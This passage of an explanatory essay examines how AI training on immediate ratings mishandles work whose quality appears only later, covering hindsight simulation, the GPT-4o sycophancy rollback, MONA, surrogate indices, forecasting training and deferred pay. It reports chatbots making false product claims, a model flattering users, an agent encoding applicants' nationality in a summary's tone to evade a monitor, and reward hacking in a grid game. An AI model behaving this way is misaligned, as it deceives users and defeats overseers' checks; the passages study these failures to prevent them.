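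Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real vending machines. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had installed seven in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Real customers can complain, lose interest or ask for things no designer thought of, but these machines must run for a full year to produce a year's results.

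## What a model learns when it is trained on immediate ratings

Few developers will wait a year for real results to train a model, so they mostly use ratings they can collect the same day. How much training on these ratings improves final quality depends on the correlation $r$ between the ratings and the real results, which is the starting point $r(0)$ of the earlier latency curve.

### Choosing the best-rated of 16 answers

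The simplest way to use a rating is to have a model write 16 answers and keep the one with the highest rating. If ratings follow a normal distribution, that answer's rating is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, but its final quality is only $1.77\,r$ standard deviations above the mean, where $r$ is the correlation between ratings and final quality.

| Correlation $r$ | Example | Average gain in final quality |
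|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | The school whose ratings favour the wrong teachers | −0.53 |
| 0.2 | A weak rating | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | The 1,000 patches, graded at delivery | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | The same patches, graded after six months | 1.41 |
| 1 | A perfect rating | 1.77 |

When the immediate rating has a correlation of 0.2 with final quality, the highest-rated answer is still worse than the average answer about 36% of the time. Choosing from more answers helps very little. A developer needs to choose from about two million answers to gain one standard deviation of final quality, compared with four if the rating were perfect.

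The figure of 1.77 assumes that the 16 ratings are independent draws from a normal distribution. If they were drawn uniformly from a fixed range, it would be 1.53. Multiplying by $r$ assumes that average final quality changes linearly with the rating. Both assumptions hold if the rating equals final quality plus an independent error, and quality and error are both normally distributed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses this model for choosing the best of several answers and finds that the true reward is a fixed fraction of the measured one.

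Under the same assumptions, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that the correlation among the top-rated answers falls extremely slowly towards zero as selection gets stricter. An overall correlation of 0.2 becomes about 0.08 among the top sixteenth and 0.05 among the top thousandth. Stricter selection brings less and less benefit, but never does harm as long as $r$ is positive.

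Training can still do harm in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that as models were optimised to score higher on an imperfect reward, the "gold" reward that stood in for the truth did not keep rising. Independent normal errors cannot explain this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes another possibility: strong optimisation reaches unusual cases where the imperfect reward and the truth are no longer correlated.

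Suppose one answer in 50 contains a false claim that always earns it the top rating. The best-rated of 16 answers will contain such a claim 28% of the time, and the best-rated of 100 will 87% of the time, so a developer who selects from more answers gets worse ones.

### Hindsight simulation

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers, and the chatbots made false claims of this kind. In the main setting, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop offers three products, each listed with a price and eight features. The customer has to ask the chatbot, which can see the full list, though the list doesn't specify every feature. The customer then buys one of the three products or nothing. Two other settings used restaurants and online courses.

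A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and compared 10,000 pairs of conversations for each task. In one version, it chose the better service straight after the conversation. In the other, it chose after making its purchase and learning whether the product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues call this second version hindsight simulation. They trained smaller models on each set of judgments.

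They measured the customers' true utility separately. A customer who bought an unsuitable product scored −1, and one who bought nothing scored 0. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying \$1,500 when \$1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67. The results for one of the smaller models, Llama-2-7B, were:

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
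|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Customers would have done better to buy nothing. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought a product that did not meet their requirement. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

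Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots and rated the service. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
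| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company comparing the chatbots by those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The differences in the other rows are far too large to be due to chance among these participants. But the study used only ten shopping scenarios with answers prepared in advance, so it is weaker evidence of how the chatbots would do across a whole shop.

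These experiments are also easier than most delayed-quality work because the information the customers lacked already existed. The product list showed whether the television had 8K resolution, so anyone who saw the list could have caught the false claim immediately. In contrast, nobody yet knows what will happen to the heartbeat patch. A simulator can show that a television will fail in its third year only if it can predict the failure.

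Liang and colleagues prove that the error from cutting a simulation short shrinks exponentially as the simulated period gets longer, though it can still shrink slowly. If a customer values each day 1% less than the day before, a 30-day simulation can leave out up to 73% of the greatest possible difference between two choices. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate for complex processes with many stages.

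### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product in April 2025. On Friday, April 25, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

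OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later, fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and does not say how much weight each signal had, so the new reward may have caused only part of the problem.

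The tests before release mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. These testers' judgment was therefore somewhat better than the user ratings OpenAI relied on.

This failure also appeared unusually quickly. Flattery is noticeable within days, but someone who left a job on the model's encouragement might not regret it for months. OpenAI said it would revise its feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should catch some slower harms, though people can stay satisfied with help that does them little good.

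### Does myopic training cost capability?

The shopping chatbot and the GPT-4o update show immediate ratings teaching bad habits. A broader argument holds that such ratings also leave models less capable than they could be:

1. Many valuable tasks have quality that nobody can see at delivery.
2. Immediate ratings do not push a model towards this hidden quality.
3. Nothing else in the model's training supplies it.
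4. The model will therefore be worse at these tasks than it could have been.

Software, medicine, investment and strategy all provide examples of hidden quality, though how much of the economy they represent is a separate question.

Immediate ratings can encourage hidden quality to some extent. For example, a reviewer who rewards clear code may also encourage code that is easy to change. In the patch example, though, the visible and hidden parts of quality are independent. Choosing the patch graded best at delivery out of 16 raises final quality by 0.71 standard deviations, but all of that gain comes from fixing visible faults, and the code handles its first change no better. When hidden quality takes effort that could go into visible quality, immediate ratings can even discourage it.

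A model can learn about delayed consequences before anyone rates its answers, so the weakest part of the argument is the claim that nothing else in training teaches it about hidden quality. It first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it written after the results were known. This text includes reports of clinical trials, accounts of failed mergers and years of bug reports. A model can learn from reports of the CAST trial, without a rater's help, that flecainide can kill heart attack survivors.

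This record has large gaps. Companies rarely publish what became of the projects they rejected, and nobody can record how an untried plan would have turned out. Little has been written about the long-term results of new kinds of work, such as how well code written by agents holds up after five years. Even a complete history would mostly teach a model what tends to work, which may not help it choose between two good plans for a particular company.

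A model may also have knowledge about consequences that it doesn't use. The shopping chatbot was given the correct product list, yet training on immediate ratings led it to contradict the list. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own model to simulate the outcomes for training, true utility reached 0.12, compared with −0.71 under immediate ratings. The model could already predict outcomes well enough to give much better advice. In this case the argument reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason, because training discouraged the model from using knowledge it already had.

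Skills learned on tasks with quick checks may also transfer to tasks with delayed consequences. A model that learns to test its own code, notice contradictions and plan several steps ahead could do the same with a five-year research plan. Liang and colleagues found some transfer of honesty. They trained Llama-3-8B only on shopping, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Its average accuracy on one set of tests for made-up facts was 0.44 before this training, 0.50 after training with hindsight and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. It also became more likely to refuse requests for private information.

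Evidence from more capable models is mixed. METR found progress on tasks that are hard to score, but newer models have barely improved on SlopCodeBench. These tests all give a result soon after the work ends, so they cannot show whether the skills transfer to decisions whose results take years.

Developers can also shorten the wait, for example by training models in simulated businesses or on past events whose outcomes they already know. Training more directly for distant results may be unwise. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training task. Such goals could give a model a reason to fake good behaviour. Carlsmith therefore asks whether developers need this kind of training, which becomes less necessary the more skills transfer from short tasks to long ones.

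Training on immediate ratings probably keeps a model from doing as well as it could on tasks whose quality shows only later, though nobody has measured by how much. People will not necessarily do these tasks better, since they often have very little feedback to learn from too.

### Approval as a substitute for results

In his 2020 post *Arguments against myopic training*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training need not produce a short-sighted model. Suppose developers know the ideal reward for every outcome. To train a model myopically, they have to score each action by the reward it earns now plus whatever the best later actions would earn. The model does well by estimating this same total whether or not its training is myopic, so it still has to think about long-term consequences. Myopic training also leaves the overseer with the hard work of forecasting those consequences.

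In the discussion that followed, Ngo gave the example of an agent that sends an email. Ordinary reinforcement learning can wait to reward the agent until a reply shows how well the email went, but a myopic overseer has to judge the email straight away.

Defenders replied that someone always has to forecast, because nobody can wait a century to score one action. This argument is strongest for tasks whose consequences take longest to appear. Training may last long enough to include the reply to an email, but not the redesign of a program three years later. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't use results that arrive after training either, so it loses its advantage unless someone simulates them.

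MONA is the most developed defence. It rewards each step partly according to an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can be as good as any other if the forecasts are perfect. If the forecasts instead assume that a particular expert will finish the task, the model does at least as well as that expert. The loss of capability therefore depends on how wrong the overseer's forecasts are.

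In one test of MONA, a model processed invented loan applications. It first summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor checked the summary for any mention of nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

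The MONA model scored about 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher without alerting the monitor. It described the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh, and learned to base its decision on the difference in tone. The only reward lost under MONA was reward that the designers did not want the model to earn. In the coding test described earlier, MONA also lowered the measured reward but produced better code.

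The drawback may be greater when the overseer misses a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first reaction would have trained the program not to play it. In January 2025, when models were much weaker, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they expected developers to detect and fix those systems' reward hacking.

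In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer with a learned model. Camera Dropbox is a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of games, while MONA with perfect approval eliminated the cheating and the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

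The large loss of capability in Heath's runs may reflect too little training. The runs were mostly single attempts with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little chance to cheat. Neither study measures how much MONA would reduce capability on real work with delayed results.

### Influencing whoever reports the result

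Waiting for the real results may help the overseer judge the work, but it also gives the agent a reason to influence how those results are reported. If an agent that builds an online shop is rewarded based on the client's report after six months, it can gain by building a good shop, but also by lowering the client's expectations early on, discouraging complaints or postponing a fault until after the review. Myopic training removes the incentive for this kind of manipulation.

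Farquhar and colleagues showed that the incentive can easily return. In the loan test, they replaced the overseer's forecast with an actual result. A separate, unchanging model read the summary and made the decision, and the score for that decision became the approval. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the other model's decisions followed the hints. Each step was still trained myopically, but the approval now depended on an outcome that the agent could influence.

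They raise this result as a concern about hindsight simulation. Liang and colleagues argue that their method avoids the problem because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said. This is true of the television's resolution, which persuasion cannot change, but less true of a client judging whether the shop was a success after reading six months of the agent's emails, which may have influenced that judgment.

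Late results are safer to reward when the agent has little influence over how people record them. Persuasion can't easily change the count of deaths in a drug trial, or the result of a test that another team writes a year later for its own change to the code. A client's opinion after six months is more informative than their opinion on the day of delivery, but the agent has also had six months to shape it.

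## Predicting late results from early evidence

A developer who can't wait six months for a client's verdict can try to predict it from the first week's evidence. The record of cancer drugs approved on early signals suggests that such a prediction needs more than a signal that correlates with the late result.

### Prentice's condition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked when researchers who compare treatments can use an early signal in place of the outcome they care about. The answer is that once they know a patient's signal, knowing the treatment as well must not improve their prediction of the outcome. With $W$ for the treatment, $S$ for the signal and $Y$ for the late outcome, the condition is

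$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S).$$

The signal must also help predict the outcome. Prentice's own version uses the death rate at each moment and the signal's whole history up to then, but the idea is the same.

A strong correlation does not guarantee this. Take eight invented patients in four matched pairs, with one of each pair treated:

| Pair | Signal, untreated | Years lived, untreated | Signal, treated | Years lived, treated |
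|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

The correlation between signal and survival is 0.80 across all eight patients and perfect within each group. Yet the treatment raises the signal by two points and shortens life by a year. Researchers who had seen only untreated patients would have expected it to add two years. Prentice's condition fails because, of the two patients with a signal of 6, the untreated one lives six years and the treated one three. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) examines the case of perfect correlation within each group.

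The reversal can also happen when a treatment affects different people differently. Suppose a streaming service makes a change that leads 900 loyal subscribers to watch an hour more each week. Another 100, who were already thinking of leaving, watch an hour less, and 50 of them cancel. Average viewing rises by 0.8 hours, but the service loses subscribers. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a case like this. *Criteria for surrogate end points* calls such reversals the "surrogate paradox" and shows that they can occur even with signals that meet several formal definitions of a surrogate.

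Whether a signal is valid depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice notes that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice also considers comparing breast screening programmes by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out rarely kill, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with advanced cancer face the same risk of dying. A definition that meets one of these requirements may fail the other.

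### The surrogate index

Several signals together may satisfy Prentice's condition when no single one does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them using two sets of data. One is a set of old records that contain both the early signals and the late outcome. The other is a new experiment, in which the outcome has not arrived yet. Researchers use the old records to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the signals,

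$$\mu(s) = E[Y \mid S = s],$$

and this prediction is the surrogate index. They then calculate it for everyone in the new experiment and subtract the untreated group's average from the treated group's. For example, suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each mathematics point goes with \$100 more in yearly earnings in the old records, and each reading point with \$50, the predicted effect is \$500 a year.

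Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial had followed participants for nine years. The researchers set aside the late results for the 5,445 participants in Riverside and tried to predict them. They fitted the index on 13,725 people at three other sites, using people's backgrounds and their employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. The programme had raised Riverside's average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over the full nine years.

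| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Six quarters of data were enough to come close to the nine-year result. The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so projecting the first six quarters forward would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%. The index allowed for this because it used the old records to estimate how strongly early employment predicts later employment.

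The method needs three assumptions. The treatment must be assigned at random, or as good as random after adjusting for people's backgrounds. The signals must together satisfy Prentice's condition. And people with the same signals and backgrounds must have the same prospects in the old records as in the new experiment.

Because Athey and colleagues had the hidden results, they could test the last two assumptions. With three calendar quarters of data, the treatment still helped to predict employment after they controlled for the signals, but with six it did not. Comparability failed, since people in Riverside had employment rates about 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with the same signals and background, a gap too large to be chance. The estimate may have stayed accurate because a gap that is the same for everyone lowers both groups' employment rates equally and cancels when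 one is subtracted from the other.

The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions. Without Prentice's condition, the six quarters of data are consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Without comparability, the range is from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4. Nor could anyone have known in 1990 that six quarters would be enough and three would not. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies.

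### When the worker is new

An index fitted on people's work may fail when an AI system does the work. Athey and colleagues describe a similar problem in advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. But a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in buying. Adding a second signal, such as time spent on the seller's website, probably reduces the prediction error.

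The same could happen with code. Suppose a company's records show that a well-documented patch takes 5 hours to change a year later and a poorly documented one takes 9. The documentation itself accounts for only one of the four hours saved, and the other three come from the care of the programmers who tend to write it. The company then adopts an agent that documents everything but is otherwise no more careful than the programmers who don't. The index predicts that the agent's patches will take 5 hours to change, but they take 8. The longer notes from clinicians who used the AI assistant in Nairobi may have affected the raters in a similar but milder way.

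A company can look for this problem before the final results arrive. If first-week signals predict the state of the code after three months less well for agents than for people, the company has little reason to trust those signals to predict the state of agents' code after three years. A good result at three months is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the signals could still become less predictive later.

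### Online experiments that ran for months

Online companies can compare early and late results more often than most organizations, because they can randomly show different versions of a service to millions of users. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied the effect of its search advertisements on users' habits. Two groups of users saw different selections of advertisements for about three months, and then both saw the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what users had learned earlier.

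Users who had seen worse advertisements became less willing to click on any. A short test would have missed much of this loss while counting the extra revenue from showing more advertisements. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. The team also built a model that predicts such changes in habits from early measures of advertisement quality. Each three-month study supplied only one data point, so even Google had very little data to fit the model.

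Such divergence may be unusual. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that an effect rarely changes from good to bad, or the reverse, between a short experiment and a long one. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions often involved the quality of content:

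| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and other low-quality content for some users | Most measures of activity up after a month | Activity down after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |

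The participants suspected that published cases make reversals seem more common than they are, because a reversal makes a more interesting story. But companies tend to stop experiments whose early results are very bad, so they never find out which would have recovered. If YouTube had stopped its experiment after three weeks, the change would have looked like a failure.

Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest signal, an earlier measurement of the same outcome. This signal works well when the company wants to predict how much people will use a service in six months and can already see how much they use it now. Employment in the GAIN study could likewise be measured early, but a patch usually has no such signal.

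Early revenue can be a misleading guide to later revenue, even though both are the same measurement. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. With only one month of data, a surrogate index produced estimates that matched the effects on 18-month revenue.

### Replaying the past

Training on past events avoids the wait in a different way, because the results have already arrived. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model on forecasting questions whose answers were known to the researchers but hidden from the model. For each question, they:

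1. froze a collection of news articles at a chosen date;
2. generated a yes-or-no question about a later event, using only those articles;
3. had the model reason from information available by that date and give a probability;
4. had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look up what happened in later news;
5. rewarded the forecast according to the answer.

If $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the reward is

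$$y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

A forecast of 90% receives a reward of −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it does not. The model gets the highest average reward by giving the probability best supported by the evidence it has. It made four forecasts per question, and training favoured the reasoning behind those that scored above the average of the four.

The training set had 5,120 questions dated from July 2024 to January 2025. Turtel and colleagues tested the model on 500 later questions generated in the same way, and on 293 written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. The table gives Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better.

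| Model | Metaculus questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times as large | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |

Training cut the smaller model's error on the Metaculus questions by 27%, to below that of the much larger model. But the untrained model was barely better than answering 50% to every question, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. The comparison also omits a baseline that gives every question the same well-chosen probability. If a quarter of the events happened, answering 25% every time would score 0.19. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how often such events happen, which is useful but requires little insight into any particular one.

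The method works only if the model doesn't already know the answers. Turtel and colleagues used only events resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, and discarded articles with missing or unclear dates. But an article can keep its original date after an editor updates it, and a developer can't always be sure where another company's training data ends.

This requirement also limits how far ahead a model can practise predicting. The questions in *Future-as-Label* concerned events days to several weeks ahead. If a model's knowledge ends in January 2026, a developer working that December can use public events to train it on consequences that took up to about ten months. For five-year consequences, the developer would need a model trained on nothing written since 2021, or private records that never entered the model's training data, possibly including a company's own history of patches.

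Replaying the past also works only for events that someone recorded. Turtel and colleagues dropped questions whose answers Gemini could not determine with high confidence. News reports cover elections and court cases well, but they seldom mention whether a small firm's new strategy worked.

The most serious limit for advice is that the record shows only what followed from the choice people made. A model trained on past mergers might learn to predict how the merged companies' shares would perform, but the record would rarely show how they would have done without the merger. One advantage of training on past events is that the model cannot influence them.

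### When the signal becomes the target

The methods shorten different waits. For a new job-training programme similar to GAIN, the surrogate index could cut the wait from nine years to 18 months, but only because researchers had already followed earlier participants for nine years. Replaying the past lets a model train on months of events in a single run. A long online experiment can help a company judge similar changes in weeks, though it saves no time for the change it tests. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a company that learns an index from experiments alone needs at least as many long experiments as the index has signals, and few companies have enough.

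All these savings are at risk if a developer trains a model to raise the early signal itself. Suppose the signal is the sum of real quality $q$ and presentation $g$, such as a confident tone, and only $q$ affects the late outcome. In the old records, $q$ and $g$ are independent, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The correlation between signal and outcome is then 0.95, and each extra point of signal predicts 0.9 points of outcome. Suppose training then raises the signal by 10 points, 2 from quality and 8 from presentation, because presentation is easier to improve. The old relation predicts that the outcome will improve by 9 points, but it improves by only 2. If training instead raises presentation by 11 points and lowers quality by 1, the signal still rises by 10 while the outcome gets worse.

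Sigerson and colleagues call this "metric gaming". A company might find that users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days. More people return on the seventh day, but the notification may not affect the reasons users used to stay for 60 days.

In Prentice's terms, training on a signal is a new treatment, and evidence that the signal worked for earlier treatments does not show that it will work for this one. *Future-as-Label* is less exposed to this problem because its reward comes from the events themselves, though a model trained this way could still exploit errors in how Gemini resolved the questions.

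Using several signals makes gaming harder, because a model has to raise all of them without improving the work. A developer can also keep one signal out of training and check whether it rises with the others. If clicks go up but the held-out signal, time on the seller's website, doesn't, clicks probably no longer predict the late result as well as they did. This check works only while the developer doesn't use the held-out signal to choose which model to keep, because repeated choices of that kind turn it into a target too.

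## Warranties, deferred pay and clawbacks

A customer who can't judge a piece of work, and has no reliable early signal of its quality, can still give the maker a reason to do it well. For example, a builder who must repair any serious cracks for ten years will want to lay proper foundations, even though nobody will see them under the floor. The customer doesn't have to predict at delivery how well the work will last, as long as the builder still has something to lose when the cracks appear.

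Warranties, deferred pay and clawbacks all make the maker bear some of the loss if the work turns out badly. They differ mainly in who holds the money in the meantime. Under a warranty, the maker has been paid and owes repairs if the work fails. With deferred pay, the employer keeps part of the money until there is evidence of how good the work was. With a clawback, the worker already has the money, and may have spent it, but must return it if a bad result appears within a set period.

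### What a warranty tells the buyer

Suppose two makers sell boilers that look identical. Within five years, 5% of the good maker's boilers break down and 30% of the bad maker's do, and each repair costs £1,000. A five-year warranty therefore costs the good maker £50 per boiler and the bad maker £300. If buyers will pay £200 more for a boiler with a warranty, the good maker gains £150 by offering one and the bad maker loses £100. Only the good maker offers it, so buyers can tell the boilers apart on the day they buy.

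In 1977 Michael Spence described how a warranty can signal quality. In 1981 Sanford Grossman argued that buyers can also learn from a missing warranty. Once the best makers offer one, buyers expect lower quality from the rest, so the best of the remaining makers have a reason to offer one too.

A warranty also rewards improvement. Better parts that made the bad boilers as reliable as the good ones would save their maker £250 in repairs, so the maker would fit them if they cost less than that. Without the warranty, buyers would pay for the repairs, and if they couldn't see the parts, the maker would have little reason to improve them.

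But breakdowns also depend on the buyer. Suppose the figures above are for boilers that their owners have serviced, at a cost of £60 over the five years, and that skipping the service adds ten percentage points to the chance of a breakdown. Servicing saves £100 in expected repairs, but a buyer with a full warranty gets none of that saving. If the warranty covers only a third of each repair, the buyer pays the other £667, so servicing saves the buyer about £67 and is worth its cost. But the better parts now save the maker only £83, so the maker will leave them out if they cost more than that. Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross analysed this two-sided problem in 1985, and it helps to explain why warranties are seldom complete.

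A boiler maker can ask for the servicing receipts, but a warranty on code is harder to write. A programmer who guarantees a patch will want to exclude faults that other people introduce later, but the missing heartbeat did no visible harm until somebody changed the program around it. A warranty that lapses at the first outside change would end just before such a fault shows. If the warranty continues, the programmer becomes liable for strangers' mistakes, and the two sides have to argue about which patch was at fault. Warranties work best when a failure is obvious and easy to trace to the maker, as when a boiler stops heating water. The failure of a merger strategy is usually hard to recognize and hard to trace to whoever devised it.

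### Ten years of liability for French builders

A long warranty is worth little if the company behind it disappears. A building firm with €50,000 in assets can't lose more than €50,000, however badly the house cracks, and a firm that expects to close next year has even less reason to prevent defects that would appear in year eight.

For ten years after the client accepts the work, a builder in France is liable under the civil code for damage that weakens the structure or makes the building unfit for its purpose. The client doesn't have to prove carelessness, and the builder can escape liability only by showing that something else caused the damage. A 1978 law requires builders to insure this liability before work starts. If the builder goes bankrupt, the insurer still covers the rest of the ten years.

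The client must take out a second policy, whose insurer pays for the repairs first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, or from that party's insurer. The family in the cracked house can then have it repaired without waiting for the architect, the mason and the soil engineer to settle whose decision caused the cracks, which can take years.

Insurance also weakens the incentive to build well, because an insured builder loses less from a bad foundation. The insurer can respond by charging more after claims, inspecting sites or refusing builders with poor records. Like the original customer, it then has to judge work whose quality will become clear only later, but it has thousands of past claims to learn from. The insurer also has to stay solvent for ten years. CBL Insurance, a New Zealand group that sold a great deal of French construction cover, collapsed in 2018.

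### How long to hold back a bonus

An employer can rarely fine someone for a mistake that surfaces four years later, but it can hold back a bonus until then. *Only Time Will Tell* (Inderst and Opp, 2019) works out how long the employer should wait. Later evidence shows more clearly whether the work was careful, but workers are usually less willing to wait for money than employers are, so a later bonus has to be larger to be worth the same to them.

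In the simplest version, a worker chooses once, unobserved, between careful and careless work. Care costs the worker an amount $c$. Let $p_H(t)$ be the chance that careful work has shown no defect by year $t$, and $p_L(t)$ the same chance for careless work. If the worker discounts the future at a yearly rate $\delta$ higher than the employer does, the smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile is

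$$b(t) = \frac{c\,e^{\delta t}}{p_H(t) - p_L(t)},$$

valued in the employer's money today and payable only if no defect has appeared. With invented figures of 10 for the cost of care and 5% for the difference in discounting, three possible dates compare as follows:

| Payment date | No defect, careful work | No defect, careless work | Bonus needed | Expected cost to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
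| Year 1 | 98% | 88% | 105 | 103 |
| Year 4 | 95% | 55% | 31 | 29 |
| Year 8 | 94% | 52% | 36 | 33 |

After one year, most careless workers would collect the bonus too. Care improves the worker's chances by only ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be very large to make care worth the effort. By year 4, care improves the chances by 40 points. Waiting until year 8 hardly improves the evidence but requires more pay to offset the worker's impatience, so year 4 is the cheapest of the three dates.

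Inderst and Opp express the general rule through what they call informativeness, which in this example is

$$I(t) = 1 - \frac{p_L(t)}{p_H(t)}.$$

The employer should keep waiting as long as $I$ grows at a rate above $\delta$. Here $I$ grows by about 47% a year between years 1 and 4, but only 1.5% a year between years 4 and 8. If the worker discounted the future only 1% a year more than the employer, waiting until year 8 would cost slightly less than waiting until year 4.

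The employer does not need to prove that work was careless, because careful workers' better odds of receiving the year-4 bonus are enough to make careful work worthwhile. This holds even though more than half of careless workers would still receive the bonus and 5% of careful workers lose it through bad luck. Similarly, a fund manager's skill might take decades to prove, but a skilled manager can still have noticeably better odds of earning a four-year bonus than an unskilled one.

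Workers with good offers elsewhere should wait less for their pay on average. Suppose a worker will take the job only for pay worth 50 to them, and a year-4 bonus worth 24 to them is enough to induce care. The employer can then pay the other 26 immediately and spend about 55 in total, compared with about 61 if all the pay were deferred to year 4. When workers also dislike risk, Inderst and Opp find that the best contract spreads payments over more dates and requires better performance for the same pay as time passes. They cite evidence that executives wait longer for their pay in firms that do more research or have more room to grow, where early results are presumably less informative.

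Delaying a reward can weaken its effect. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015), loan officers from Indian banks assessed real past loan applications. Strong rewards for profitable loans led them to screen applicants more carefully and make better decisions, but the effect was weaker when the researchers paid the rewards three months later. The banks already knew how these loans had turned out, so the delay gave the researchers no new evidence. A bank that waits to see whether borrowers repay also weakens the incentive, but it learns whether the loans were good, a benefit the experiment didn't measure.

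### When a regulator requires the delay

Banks left to choose for themselves may defer too little pay, because customers and taxpayers bear part of the loss when a bank's loans go bad. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries began to require deferral.

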